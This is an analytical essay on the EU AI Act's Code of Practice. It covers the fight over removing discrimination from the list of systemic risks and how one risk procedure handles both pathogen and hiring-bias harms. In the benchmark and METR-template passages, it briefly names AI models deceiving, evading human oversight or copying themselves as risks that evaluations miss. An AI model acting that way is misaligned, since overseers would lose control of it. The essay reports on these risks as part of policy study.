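According to the joint letter, the chairs defended the shorter list as making compliance "as easy as possible", because it followed a type of safety framework many companies already used. Such a framework is a company's own policy for testing its strongest models and deciding when they are too dangerous to release. The letter's footnotes list nine, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Amazon and xAI.

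The groups replied that all but one of these frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. They were right that this made the frameworks a poor guide to the law. Companies had written them voluntarily, mostly about weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. If the drafters based their list of risks on what companies already did, the Code would leave out the risks those companies had neglected.

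But the chairs' argument had some merit. A company with working tests for biological weapons can comply quickly on that risk, while one that must invent a way to measure discrimination across thousands of possible uses will take longer and may do it badly. That would justify more time or simpler requirements for discrimination. It is a weak reason for leaving discrimination off the list, particularly as the drafters had accepted only three months earlier that it could be assessed using established practice.

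#### Harms that arise in products rather than in models

The groups reported a second defence, that threats to fundamental rights and to children arise more clearly in finished AI systems than in the underlying models, and that the companies building those systems are better placed to address these threats. In hiring, for example, a model's developer does not choose which jobs an employer advertises, what score leads to rejection or whether a person checks the result.

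In reply, the groups pointed to recitals of the Act that give model providers a particular responsibility because so many products depend on their models. They argued that a provider must assess every systemic risk over the model's whole life, even if other companies have legal duties covering the same harm. They also cited a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that developers can identify such hazards in practice.

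The groups had the better legal argument, since Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from the use of a model. Both sides had a point about what is practical. The developer can test its model for dialect bias, which every product built on the model may inherit, but it cannot see what happens inside each employer's software. The drafters had allowed for this in December, when they wrote that a provider might be able to assess some risks but not mitigate them. They could have kept discrimination on the list on those terms and made the developer responsible for testing its model and warning its customers.

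The drafters also applied the argument unevenly. They described harmful manipulation as a risk that exists when a model, once integrated into an AI system, enables that system to use deceptive techniques. This harm too arises in the finished product, but they kept it on the mandatory list.

#### Coverage by other laws

CDT disputed that existing EU digital law covers the risks the drafters removed from the list. Even if it does, overlap with another rule could not have been enough on its own to remove a risk. The drafters again made an exception for manipulation, keeping it on the list even though they defined it partly by reference to the Commission's guidelines on AI practices that the Act already prohibits.

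More charitably, the drafters may have dropped discrimination because they thought that, unlike manipulation, it does not grow sharply as models become more capable. This would fit the first sentence of their note, on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The groups called that reading of the Act flawed. But if this was the drafters' real reason, their arguments about existing frameworks, finished products and other laws were secondary, and the groups spent much of their letter rebutting them.

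### What the critics expected to follow

The groups mainly feared that companies would stop looking for risks. In their view, the earlier drafts had a provider investigate what risks its model posed, whereas the third would have it choose risks from a list. They predicted that outside experts would therefore test only for the risks a company had already selected. Firms building products on the model would not learn about other risks, because the provider could say it had no information to share about risks it had never selected. Responsibility would then shift to those firms, although they know the model less well than its developer does.

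This chain of consequences is plausible, because nearly everything in the Code depends on companies identifying their risks first. A risk that isn't identified gets no analysis, no threshold for what is acceptable and no safeguards. The groups were less fair to the draft when they called identification a free choice, because they left out the measure that required signatories to select foreseeable risks.

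They also warned that the draft would be a bad model for the harmonised standard due to succeed the Code. If the standards bodies copied the Code's layout, a temporary compromise over discrimination could become permanent, in a document with more legal force than the Code. This may have been the groups' strongest practical point, and it does not depend on how one reads "specific to".

Their appeal to international consensus was weaker. They quoted the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, which counts scams, abuse images, biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI. This shows that the harms are real and that experts take them seriously. But harms that were already well established by early 2025 came largely from models available at the time or older ones, which somewhat supports those who say these harms aren't specific to the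 most advanced models.

### The negotiators' intervention

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft, people who had negotiated the Act sent Virkkunen their own letter. *Civil society's urgent warning* identifies them as the rapporteur who led Parliament's work on the law, shadow rapporteurs who followed it for other political groups, and representatives of the Spanish presidency, which negotiated for the member states. The signatories therefore came from different political groups and from both of the institutions that pass EU laws.

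The negotiators insisted that providers must assess threats to fundamental rights. The civil-society groups report that the negotiators also thought the Act's definition already makes systemic risks "significant", through their reach or foreseeable effects, and did not need to be narrowed further by severity. Severity was central to the drafters' method. The third draft listed speed, irreversibility and the power of small groups to cause great harm among the features that companies should consider when deciding whether another risk was systemic. None of these is in Article 3(65). A company that relied on them would tend to classify catastrophic hazards as systemic but leave out slow, widespread harms.

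The letter made the chairs' position awkward, though it did not bind the drafters. The chairs had presented the shorter list partly as a closer fit with the Act, and the people who had agreed its text were now telling the Commission that the list was not a closer fit.

### The camps do not divide neatly

Some safety organisations joined rights groups in demanding that the Code list threats to fundamental rights among the types of systemic risk. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on the governance of advanced AI, and Pour Demain, the policy organisation that had called for more staff to supervise general-purpose models, both signed *Civil society's urgent warning*, which made this demand.

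The groups also asked only for additions. They did not propose in the letter that weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control be removed or given less attention. They mentioned loss of control as an example of a risk that the draft properly included, and complained that rights did not get the same treatment. An organisation mainly worried about catastrophe could sign this without giving anything up, unless it believed that a longer list would weaken the work on the hazards it cared about. The Future Society and Pour Demain both signed, so they evidently did not think that danger was great enough to refuse.

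Two signatures do not establish what safety organisations in general wanted. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, which also work on large-scale risks from AI, did not sign the letter, but organisations stay off joint letters for many reasons, so this is not evidence that they favoured a shorter list.

The most notable public request for a narrower duty came from the chairs themselves, who wanted it confined to risks specific to the frontier. Bengio and some of his colleagues are prominent in AI safety, so some people in that field did want a narrower duty. But they were writing as drafters whom the Commission had appointed, and their stated concern was the growing number of models that the rules would cover. They did not claim that work on discrimination would take time away from work on weapons.

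The rights groups also had different concerns. 5Rights focused on children, which explains why abuse images feature so heavily in the letter. Several academics also signed, as did the European Writers' Council, which represents authors. CDT concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the text of the Act. They could agree on restoring fundamental rights to the list partly because the phrase is broad enough to cover all these concerns. A request to make one specific harm mandatory would have forced them to choose between them.

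Industry's influence is harder to trace. The groups feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up", and the chairs certainly had an incentive to do so, since a voluntary code that few companies sign achieves little. The drafters' own argument about ease of compliance is consistent with such pressure, but it shows only that they had companies' convenience in mind, not that any company demanded that they remove discrimination from the list of risks.

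In the third draft, the drafters dropped a requirement to monitor models after retirement because it seemed hard to carry out, particularly for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They did not give openness as a reason for any of their changes to the list of risks.

### The compromise of July 2025

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the final text. It changes the provisions around the mandatory list but keeps the same four entries, now called specified risks, and does not restore discrimination to the list.

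The appendix now opens with five types of risk, which the drafters took from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The four specified risks come later and are drawn from these types. In March, the four came first, and the broad types were listed below them for "potential consideration" by companies, a phrase the drafters have since removed.

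Signatories must identify systemic risks by two routes. One is the list of four. The other, open identification, is a search that each company carries out for itself in three steps:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, based on the five types.
2. It analyses the characteristics of each, including how fast the harm would spread, whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, and what features of the model might cause it.
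3. It decides which of them are systemic risks of this model.

For the first step, the drafters provided examples that signatories "will draw upon". These include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, abuse images and non-consensual intimate images, along with some newer entries such as public mental health and the concentration of power. Under the third draft, a company had to act only if it could reasonably foresee another systemic risk. Now it has to look for other systemic risks before it knows whether there are any.

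When a company looks for risks, it must also consider serious incidents and near misses, experience with similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel that advises it. The last of these gives the AI Office, as supervisor, some influence over the search. If it published findings on dialect bias in hiring, for example, a signatory could hardly ignore them when compiling its list of risks.

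The drafters made smaller changes in the same direction. They added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. They separated the features of a systemic risk into essential ones, which come from the Act, and contributing ones, such as speed and irreversibility, so slowness alone no longer casts doubt on whether a harm is systemic. They added reach to the contributing features, which helps the case for treating discrimination as a systemic risk. They also restored references to large populations, democratic processes and fundamental rights to the entry on manipulation, which had concentrated on individual behaviour in the March version.

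A risk found through open identification must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. A provider would find it very hard to leave discrimination off its initial list, but at the third step it could rule the risk out by arguing that its older models discriminate just as much. The later stages of the Code would then not apply to that risk. Providers have no such option for the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen. They must analyse that risk and decide whether it is acceptable, even if they are confident that the model is harmless.

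### How far the final text met the objections

The drafters gave way on the groups' central complaint, that investigating risks had become optional. The search is now compulsory and explicitly covers fundamental rights. The groups ended *Civil society's urgent warning* by asking for these risks to appear "in the list of types of systemic risk". Read literally, even that request succeeded, since the final appendix lists types of risk, with fundamental rights fourth. The change also makes the Code a better starting point for a future standard than the March draft would have been.

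The groups, however, clearly hoped for more than a heading. They wanted companies to assess discrimination and abuse images in every case, which the final text does not guarantee. Their worry about outside testing also stands, since independent evaluators examine only the systemic risks that a company has identified. People who think large-scale discrimination is plainly systemic will see the compromise as a duty to consider doing what the law already demands, while those who doubt this will find the compromise about right because it makes companies look at the evidence without deciding the answer in advance. How well it works depends mostly on how honestly companies carry out the third step and how closely the AI Office checks them.

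The chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", though they admitted to difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". They had also asked the Commission to confine the duty to the frontier. If it agreed and applied that limit strictly, providers would have much less to find through open identification. The value of what the rights groups had gained therefore depended partly on the Commission's answer.

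Companies' decisions on whether to sign the Code are weak evidence of what they thought of its list of risks. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the duty to search for threats to fundamental rights did not stop it from signing. Meta refused to sign any of the three chapters, so its refusal does not show whether the sorting of risks affected its decision.

A signatory that drops discrimination at the third step must keep a record of the key decisions in its risk assessment and give it to the AI Office on request. The public cannot request this record. Companies publish summaries of their safety reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and a summary of the systemic risks a company found need not mention those it considered and ruled out. The groups that fought over the list in March 2025 may therefore be unable to check whether companies are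 taking the search for risks seriously, and will have to rely on the AI Office to request the records.

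## Whether one procedure can assess both kinds of risk

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must take every systemic risk it identifies through the same steps before it puts a model on the market. A single hypothetical model can illustrate whether those steps suit both kinds of risk. As in the earlier examples, it might help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and hiring tools that software firms build on it might mark down applicants who write in a minority dialect.

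### Identification and scenarios

Measure 2.1 in the European Commission's text of the chapter includes the pathogen risk automatically, but the provider has to add discrimination through open identification. To decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk of the new model, the provider needs test results from its older models, which it has, and some idea of how many employers use tools based on the new one, which it may have to get from its customers. This example assumes the provider decides that it is a systemic risk, so both risks go on to the next step.

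Measure 2.2 requires providers to write scenarios describing how each risk could turn into harm. Providers choose how many to write and in how much detail, as long as the choice is appropriate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes a short scenario in which a malicious person with basic knowledge of biology gets step-by-step guidance from the model on genetically modifying a pathogen, obtaining equipment and cultivation. Until that person enters a laboratory, the scenario involves only one user and one model, so a provider with a few biologists can work out most of it in-house.

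The hiring scenario involves more people, and none of them needs to mean any harm. They include the employer, its recruiters, and the software firm that writes the instructions for scoring applications. The same model could keep thousands of people from getting an interview when used in one employer's tool, but nobody when used in another's, if the recruiter there reads every application. A provider therefore has to write scenarios for several typical tools, or pick one and accept that it may have missed the worst case.

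METR's template includes sample scenarios for cyber-attacks, weapons, automated AI research and deceptive models, but none for discrimination. METR describes them as examples only, so the omission doesn't show that a discrimination scenario can't be written. But a company that starts from the template would have to write its own.

### What an evaluation can measure

Before testing, the provider gathers background information under Measure 3.1. Suggested methods include incident databases, expert panels and interviews with people the model may affect. Measure 3.2 then requires state-of-the-art evaluations. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) interprets the Code as requiring tests that target particular scenarios and match the expected use, with more extensive testing when lighter tests warrant it. This approach works for both kinds of risk. The provider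 can start with an inexpensive test, such as a virology quiz or a few thousand paired job applications, and pay for a laboratory trial with novices or a full mock-up of a hiring tool if the results are worrying.

The tests, however, have different aims. For the pathogen, the provider wants to know the most the model can do, because one attacker who finds the right way to ask is enough. Testers therefore use a version with few or no safeguards, give it tools and push it as hard as a skilled attacker would. For hiring, the provider wants to know what the model usually does in ordinary use. Pushing the model to produce its most prejudiced ranking would reveal little about how it treats applicants when employers haven't asked for prejudice.

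The Code's appendix on evaluations allows for both kinds of risk. Testers must match the skills of the relevant attackers and the context in which people are likely to use the model. But they need to match existing tools that run on similar models only if the provider knows about them, so a provider unaware of a particular hiring tool has no duty to imitate it.

The provider or its contractor has all the results of a laboratory trial with novices. It can also measure the difference in scores between paired job applications, but only in its own imitation of a hiring tool, because the software firm holds the real tool's instructions and the employer holds the real applications.

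Public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not fill these gaps. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which capability or tendency in the Code each question tests. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for false statements and 31.2 percent tested for unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

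The study is a better guide to what the benchmarks leave out than to how well they cover bias. One of the six benchmarks, BBQ, consists of 58,492 questions about social bias, which make up 30 percent of the collection. Yet the two averages leave only about 7 percent for everything other than false statements and unreliability, so the sorting model must have put many of BBQ's questions under headings other than bias or judged them irrelevant. Also, a model that answers questions about prejudice correctly may still rank applications unfairly.

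Specialised tests on pathogens exist outside that collection, and METR lists several on virology and laboratory protocols. It adds that benchmark scores do not clearly indicate a model's capacity for real-world harm. Bias scores have the same limitation, but an employer's records could eventually show how inaccurate a bias test was.

### Probability and severity

The provider must next model how the harm would unfold (Measure 3.3) and estimate its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). It may express the estimate in words such as "moderate", as a grid of probability against impact, or in figures such as a percentage and an amount of damage in euros. The figures below, including the prices, are invented to show what happens when a provider multiplies probability by severity.

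| | Pathogen | Hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| How often | The model adds 2 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a release | Tools wrongly reject 1 percent of 2 million applications a year from writers of the dialect |
| How bad | 500,000 deaths | One lost interview each time |
| Average harm per year | 100 deaths | 20,000 lost interviews |
| Price per unit of harm | €3 million | €500 |
| Average cost per year | €300 million | €10 million |

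On these figures, the pathogen is thirty times worse than the hiring tools, but that ranking depends on the 2 in 10,000, which is a guess. If the true figure is 2 in a million, the average falls to one death a year, or €3 million, and the hiring tools are more than three times worse. Nobody can check which figure is right, because under either one a century would very probably pass without a release.

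The average also leaves out the added harm when the deaths all come at once. If half a million people died in a single year, hospitals would be full and much else would fail at the same time. The price per death does not include those further losses.

In the hiring case, the frequency is easier to estimate, but the total doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose the 2 million applications come from 40,000 people who each apply 50 times. The 20,000 wrongful rejections could mean that 20,000 people lose one interview each, or that 400 people are turned down all 50 times. The second outcome is quite possible if many employers' tools run on the same model and it reacts to the same writing in the same way. The estimate is €10 million either way, even though the 400 people have in effect been shut out of work.

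A provider must also choose what the probability refers to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that even a forecaster's "40 percent chance of rain" is ambiguous. In the hiring example, the chance of a wrongful rejection is 1 percent for a single application and about 40 percent for a person who applies 50 times, if the errors are independent. It is practically certain that somebody will be wrongly rejected. A provider filling in a grid could therefore defend either "unlikely" or "certain", with quite different results.

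Gasiola and colleagues call the exploitation of such choices "risk hacking". They worry that companies which choose their own method of measurement may choose one that puts their product in a lower risk class. They discuss the Act's rules on AI systems rather than general-purpose models, but the definition of risk is the same, and the Code lets the provider choose the format of the estimate. The pathogen estimate is just as open to risk hacking, since a provider can pick a low probability that nobody can refute.

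A more basic objection is that a price of €500 reduces unequal treatment to a small loss of income. Gasiola and colleagues cite scholars who consider it contradictory to put a value on a fundamental right, but themselves think numbers and rights can be reconciled if the assessor weighs the competing interests and takes a "severity-first" approach. For the hiring tools, the provider would presumably have to judge how serious unequal treatment is before the small loss per application makes it look trivial. For the pathogen, mass death would count as grave however low its estimated probability. Severity-first reasoning thus guards against the main distortion in each case, but it doesn't provide a way to rank the two risks.

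### What counts as acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify its criteria. As CSET points out, it must set them in advance, so it cannot simply relax them when a release date approaches. It can still revise them if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues more broadly that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) similarly finds that the Code gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management. Both criticisms apply as much to catastrophic hazards, such as pathogens, as to societal harms, such as those in hiring.

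Providers normally define risk tiers, which must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. In METR's template, a model reaches the CBRN tier if its expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Since nobody can test that directly, METR suggests comparing the model's scores on biological benchmarks with those of three 2025 models that their developers had treated as possibly this dangerous. A company whose models have already reached this tier needs a higher one, which METR suggests setting at help that would bring experts up to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

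Tiers like these suit a hazard that appears as models become more capable. They are a poor fit for the hiring tools, because a weak model can rank applicants unfairly and a more capable one may do so less. The provider may include a model's tendencies in the definition of a tier, but only in addition to its capabilities, so a limit on bias alone would not qualify as a tier.

Measure 4.1 therefore contains an exception that lets a provider use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four specified ones. Discrimination can meet both conditions, but the pathogen fails the second because it falls under one of the four specified risks.

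The provider of the hypothetical model might, for example, refuse to release it if the average score gap between two dialect versions of the same application exceeds one point out of 100. It could check this with its own tests. However, a one-point gap that makes little difference when an employer interviews half of all applicants matters a great deal when 3,000 people compete for ten places. A sensible criterion would therefore have to cover how customers use the scores as well as the scores themselves.

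### Whether the exception creates two duties

The exception lowers the formal requirements. The Code does not expressly require the alternative criteria to be measurable, or to include a level that the model has yet to reach. A provider must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers. A provider could adopt a criterion such as "no serious and unaddressed bias", and it would be hard to show that any model had failed it.

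The rest of the procedure still applies, with the same obligations as for the pathogen. The provider must explain why its criterion keeps the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, and bring in independent evaluators unless an exemption applies. If the model fails, the provider may not release it as it is.

The exception also does not separate societal harms from catastrophic hazards. Harmful manipulation is at least partly a societal harm, but it must have tiers because it is a specified risk. There may be nobody who yet knows how to define those tiers. METR's template lists safeguards against manipulation but leaves the definition of the tier blank. Major industrial accidents are sudden and deadly, yet a provider that identified a risk of them through its own search could use other criteria if tiers were unsuitable.

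The provider must also consider the two risks together at the end of Measure 4.1, when it decides whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. METR notes that the Code prescribes no method and gives examples of quite different approaches. One sets a ceiling for a particular disaster, such as a 10 percent annual chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another multiplies likelihood by impact. A provider using ceilings never has to add lost interviews to deaths, but if it adds up the products of likelihood and impact to get a total, it must again measure both harms in a common unit.

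The Code contains one duty with two standards for deciding what is acceptable, and the looser standard is available for discrimination. This is defensible because a capability tier for bias would measure the wrong thing. But the duty would be weaker for discrimination in practice if the AI Office accepted criteria too vague for any model to fail. The Office could prevent this without changing the Code by requiring that "appropriate" criteria be ones a tester can check.

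### The decision to release and the choice of safeguards

Measure 4.2 allows the provider to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Withholding the model is a natural response to the pathogen risk, because one user in a million could be enough to cause the harm. It would be drastic for the hiring tools, because translators and programmers would lose the model over a bias that harms people in recruitment. A licence that forbids using the model to rank applicants, or allows it only after an audit, would fit that harm better. Measure 4.2 mentions such usage restrictions, but the provider would depend on its customers to obey them.

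The difference is even wider for safeguards in the model, which Measure 5.1 covers. Before releasing a model that has reached the CBRN tier in METR's template, a developer would check the identity of users who want advanced biological help, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter its inputs and outputs. Testers would also have to spend thousands of hours on the model without finding a general way around its safeguards. These measures assume an adversary whose requests look suspicious when examined closely enough.

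A request to rank twenty applications doesn't look suspicious, and the answer may not either. The unfairness shows only when someone compares many answers, so a filter that inspects one exchange at a time can detect little of it. The provider would do better to retrain the model on examples that reward equal scores for equal qualifications, or to give software firms a tool that tests for dialect bias before they sell their product. Measure 5.1 mentions both changes to the model's behaviour and tools for others. It also requires safeguards to withstand attack where appropriate, which is vital for preventing misuse in the pathogen case but mostly irrelevant when an employer wants a fair ranking.

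### Whether experts favoured the same measures for both

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts which safeguards would work against which risks. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey. Each rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN, and harmful bias and discrimination. The experts could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, and they chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

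Eight measures stood out. For each, the middle column of the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that it would be effective. The last column summarises what some of the experts wrote about the measure's fit.

| Measure | Agreement | Comments on fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Valuable for CBRN; some thought it less useful for bias |
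| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Easier for concrete risks such as CBRN |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | Suited to well-defined risks, including CBRN and bias |
| Outside review of the company's testing | 63–83% | Better for cybersecurity than for broad societal effects |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 66–75% | Perhaps especially useful for bias |
| Risk committees and similar governance | 59–79% | Better for concrete risks such as CBRN |
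| Limits that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Useful for CBRN; hard to define for bias |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Useful for CBRN; doubtful for bias |

At least half of the experts supported each of the eight measures for all four risks. Support varied most for filters, with a gap of 33 percentage points between the highest and lowest figures, and for limits that trigger a halt, with a gap of 27. It varied least for whistleblower protection, with a gap of 9. The ranges do not show which risk had the lowest figure, but the comments suggest that filters and halting limits work better when one can say exactly what is forbidden. The exception in Measure 4.1 addresses the same problem of defining what is forbidden.

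In their comments on measures outside the top eight, the experts distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of risk. They thought that removing specific knowledge from a model, running emergency drills and checking customers' identities were better suited to CBRN or other acute threats than to bias. Several favoured careful selection of training data to address bias, but opinions differed on its value against other risks. One considered strong information security less relevant to discrimination, because that harm mostly comes from people misusing models they obtained legitimately.

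These are opinions about safeguards under ideal conditions, because Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. The percentages are also weak evidence of what specialists in either field think, since only about 12 of the 76 participants worked mainly on CBRN and about 14 on discrimination. About six worked in industry, so the finding that at least 91 percent considered every measure feasible comes mostly from people who would not have to implement the measures. The survey also asked about halting limits set by a third party, whereas under the Code each provider sets its own.

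The survey is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft of the Code appeared, and the experts had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in mind. METR's template of August 2025 follows a similar pattern. Its safeguards against weapons are mainly technical barriers, while its safeguards against manipulation also rely on coordination with the firms that use the model, such as social media platforms. METR offered these as examples and did not test them, so the template agrees with the survey about design but adds no evidence that the safeguards work.

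### What the provider can see after release

Measure 3.5 requires monitoring for as long as the model is on the market. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can check its logs for signs of the pathogen risk. A series of requests about cultivating a virus may stand out, and the provider can ban the user and alert the police before anyone is harmed. The logs don't show what the user does in a laboratory, but they are some of the best early evidence.

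With the hiring tools, no single party has enough information to see the discrimination. The provider may process every application without knowing who got an interview. The employer knows who was interviewed but may have no record of which applicants write in the dialect. The software firm knows its own instructions and perhaps the scores. Rejected applicants have the most reason to complain, but they know only that they were rejected.

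The Code partly reflects this. Its suggested monitoring methods include user feedback, talks with affected groups and support for independent research. A provider that sells its own hiring tool must monitor the model inside it. For other firms' tools, however, the provider need only document what it knows about how those firms use the model. It must tell them where to report serious incidents, but the Code cannot oblige them to collect the figures that would reveal one.

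Reporting deadlines differ as well. Under Measure 9.3, the provider has ten days to report a death in which its model was involved and fifteen days to report a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The five-day difference matters less than when the periods start, which is only when the provider learns of its model's involvement. Governments would search hard for the cause of an epidemic, though they might struggle to trace it to a conversation with a chatbot, whereas quite possibly nobody would investigate ten thousand unfair rejections.

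### Which steps the two risks can share

One procedure can assess both kinds of risk if that means following the same steps in the same order and keeping the same records. The teams assessing each risk need access to the same model, and outside evaluators can use the same secure arrangements. A common duty to write down scenarios, tests and reasons also lets the AI Office see whether a company took one risk less seriously than the other. Separate procedures would duplicate the steps, access arrangements and records.

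The two kinds of risk need different tests, different acceptance criteria and mostly different safeguards. The exception in Measure 4.1 should be read as permitting only those differences. The estimates can share a format, but a provider should not rank the two risks by multiplying probability by severity, because the result depends on unverifiable guesses for one and arbitrary values for the other.

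The shared procedure is weakest at monitoring. A provider can do every earlier step for the hiring tools with its own staff and a realistic imitation of a tool, but only employers' records can show whether the real tools discriminate. The Code gives the provider no right to those records, so it would have to obtain them by contract, for instance by licensing the model for recruitment only to firms that agree to report how many applicants from each group their customers reject.

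## The argument that a broad duty takes attention from catastrophe

Sharing a procedure saves a provider some work, but somebody still has to run the extra tests that discrimination calls for. According to the dilution argument, those hours come out of the work on catastrophic hazards. It rests on four premises:

1. Providers and the AI Office can spend only a limited amount of effort on risk.
2. A longer list of risks spreads that effort more thinly.
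3. Effort drifts away from catastrophic hazards, towards risks that are easier to measure or politically more pressing.
4. A missed catastrophe costs more than better work on the other risks can gain.

If all four are true, a narrower duty would prevent more harm than a broad one.

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter came close to making this argument. In their statement on the European Commission's final text, they warned that the AI Office had few staff, who always had urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI development. They also wanted the duty to cover few companies and only risks specific to the frontier. But they did not claim that work on societal harms weakens work on weapons or loss of control. The idea that effort shifts towards measurable tasks comes from economics and the study of public administration, and its proponents were not writing about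 AI. Neither group applies the point about longer lists to the AI Act or compares the downsides, so those two premises are included only to complete the argument.

### How rewards pull effort towards measurable tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how such drift can happen. They studied a principal who pays an agent to do more than one task. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such plans feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. Pay affects how teachers divide their time as well as how hard they work.

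In one version of the model, the agent puts some effort into a task the principal can measure (task 1) and some into a task she cannot measure at all (task 2). She pays a wage that rises by α for each unit of measured performance. The best α for her is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are her gains from a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the agent's cost of extra effort rises, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ shows how much effort on task 2 falls when the agent puts one more unit into task 1. The numerator is therefore the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the other. The denominator reduces the reward further if the agent dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²).

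If the tasks compete for the same hours, the ratio is positive and the best reward for the measured task is smaller, possibly zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the principal should reward the measured task more. Much of the dilution argument depends on which case applies to work on discrimination and pathogens.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he takes care, and without care the job is worthless to her. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides it between punctuality and care. Any bonus for punctuality makes him put all his effort into punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus.

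Under the Code, the AI Office is the principal and the provider is the agent. Bias tests are much easier to run and count than pathogen tests, so if the AI Office gave credit for completed tests, a provider would have a reason to move staff from pathogen testing to bias testing.

Suppose a provider has ten evaluators, each of whom can complete either 20 bias tests or 2 pathogen tests in a year. Each person running pathogen tests has a 15 percent chance of finding a dangerous weakness if the model has one, and each person running bias tests has a 50 percent chance of finding a serious bias if there is one. The chances are independent, and all these figures are invented.

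| People on pathogen / on bias | Tests completed | Chance of finding the dangerous weakness | Chance of finding the serious bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 20 | 80% | 0% |
| 8 / 2 | 56 | 73% | 75% |
| 3 / 7 | 146 | 39% | 99% |

Under a duty limited to catastrophic hazards, all ten people work on the pathogen. Adding discrimination to the duty and assigning two people to it lowers the chance of finding the dangerous weakness from 80 to 73 percent. If the AI Office judges providers by the number of tests they complete, and the manager responds by moving five more people to discrimination, the number of tests more than doubles, but the chance of finding the weakness falls to 39 percent. A manager who cared only about the number of tests would move the last three as well, but the Code requires the company to assess CBRN risks.

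In this example, 7 percentage points are lost to the longer list and another 34 to the bad reward. Legislators could avoid both losses by removing discrimination from the duty. The model supports that remedy in theory, since a principal can encourage one task by no longer rewarding a competing one. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that the best arrangement gives the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger rewards for the first. The provider could give two people targets for bias tests and have outside experts judge the methods of the other eight. It would then keep the 73 percent without a change in the law.

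### Agencies with several goals

Biber (2009) applied this reasoning to US federal agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. He concluded that an agency will do too little for a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with a more measurable one. His main case is the US Forest Service, which has to manage its land for timber, recreation, water and wildlife. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which are often hard to find.

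This can happen even in an agency that shares its legislators' aims and is not under industry's influence, as long as its officials know they will be judged by what others can see. Biber doubts that agencies can usually correct the problem themselves by inventing better measures, partly because they recruit people committed to the established mission, who may see little reason to change it.

He adds that rewards are much less precise in government than in business. Legislators can hold an unpleasant hearing or cut a budget, but they cannot pay officials for each test. The AI Office may therefore shift its attention less than the ten-person team in the example.

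Biber's remedies include splitting the agency, ordering it to develop better measures, and having another agency comment on its decisions or veto them. All of them have drawbacks. For example, a veto protects a neglected goal better than a comment does, but it produces more litigation. His analysis thus supports addressing drift but does not clearly favor a narrower mandate as the way to do it.

### How few people the AI Office has

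The evidence that effort is limited is strongest for the AI Office. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on implementing the AI Act, and called for more than 200. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that the total had passed 140 by the time Virkkunen answered a parliamentary question in 2026. More than 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, which supervises the most capable models.

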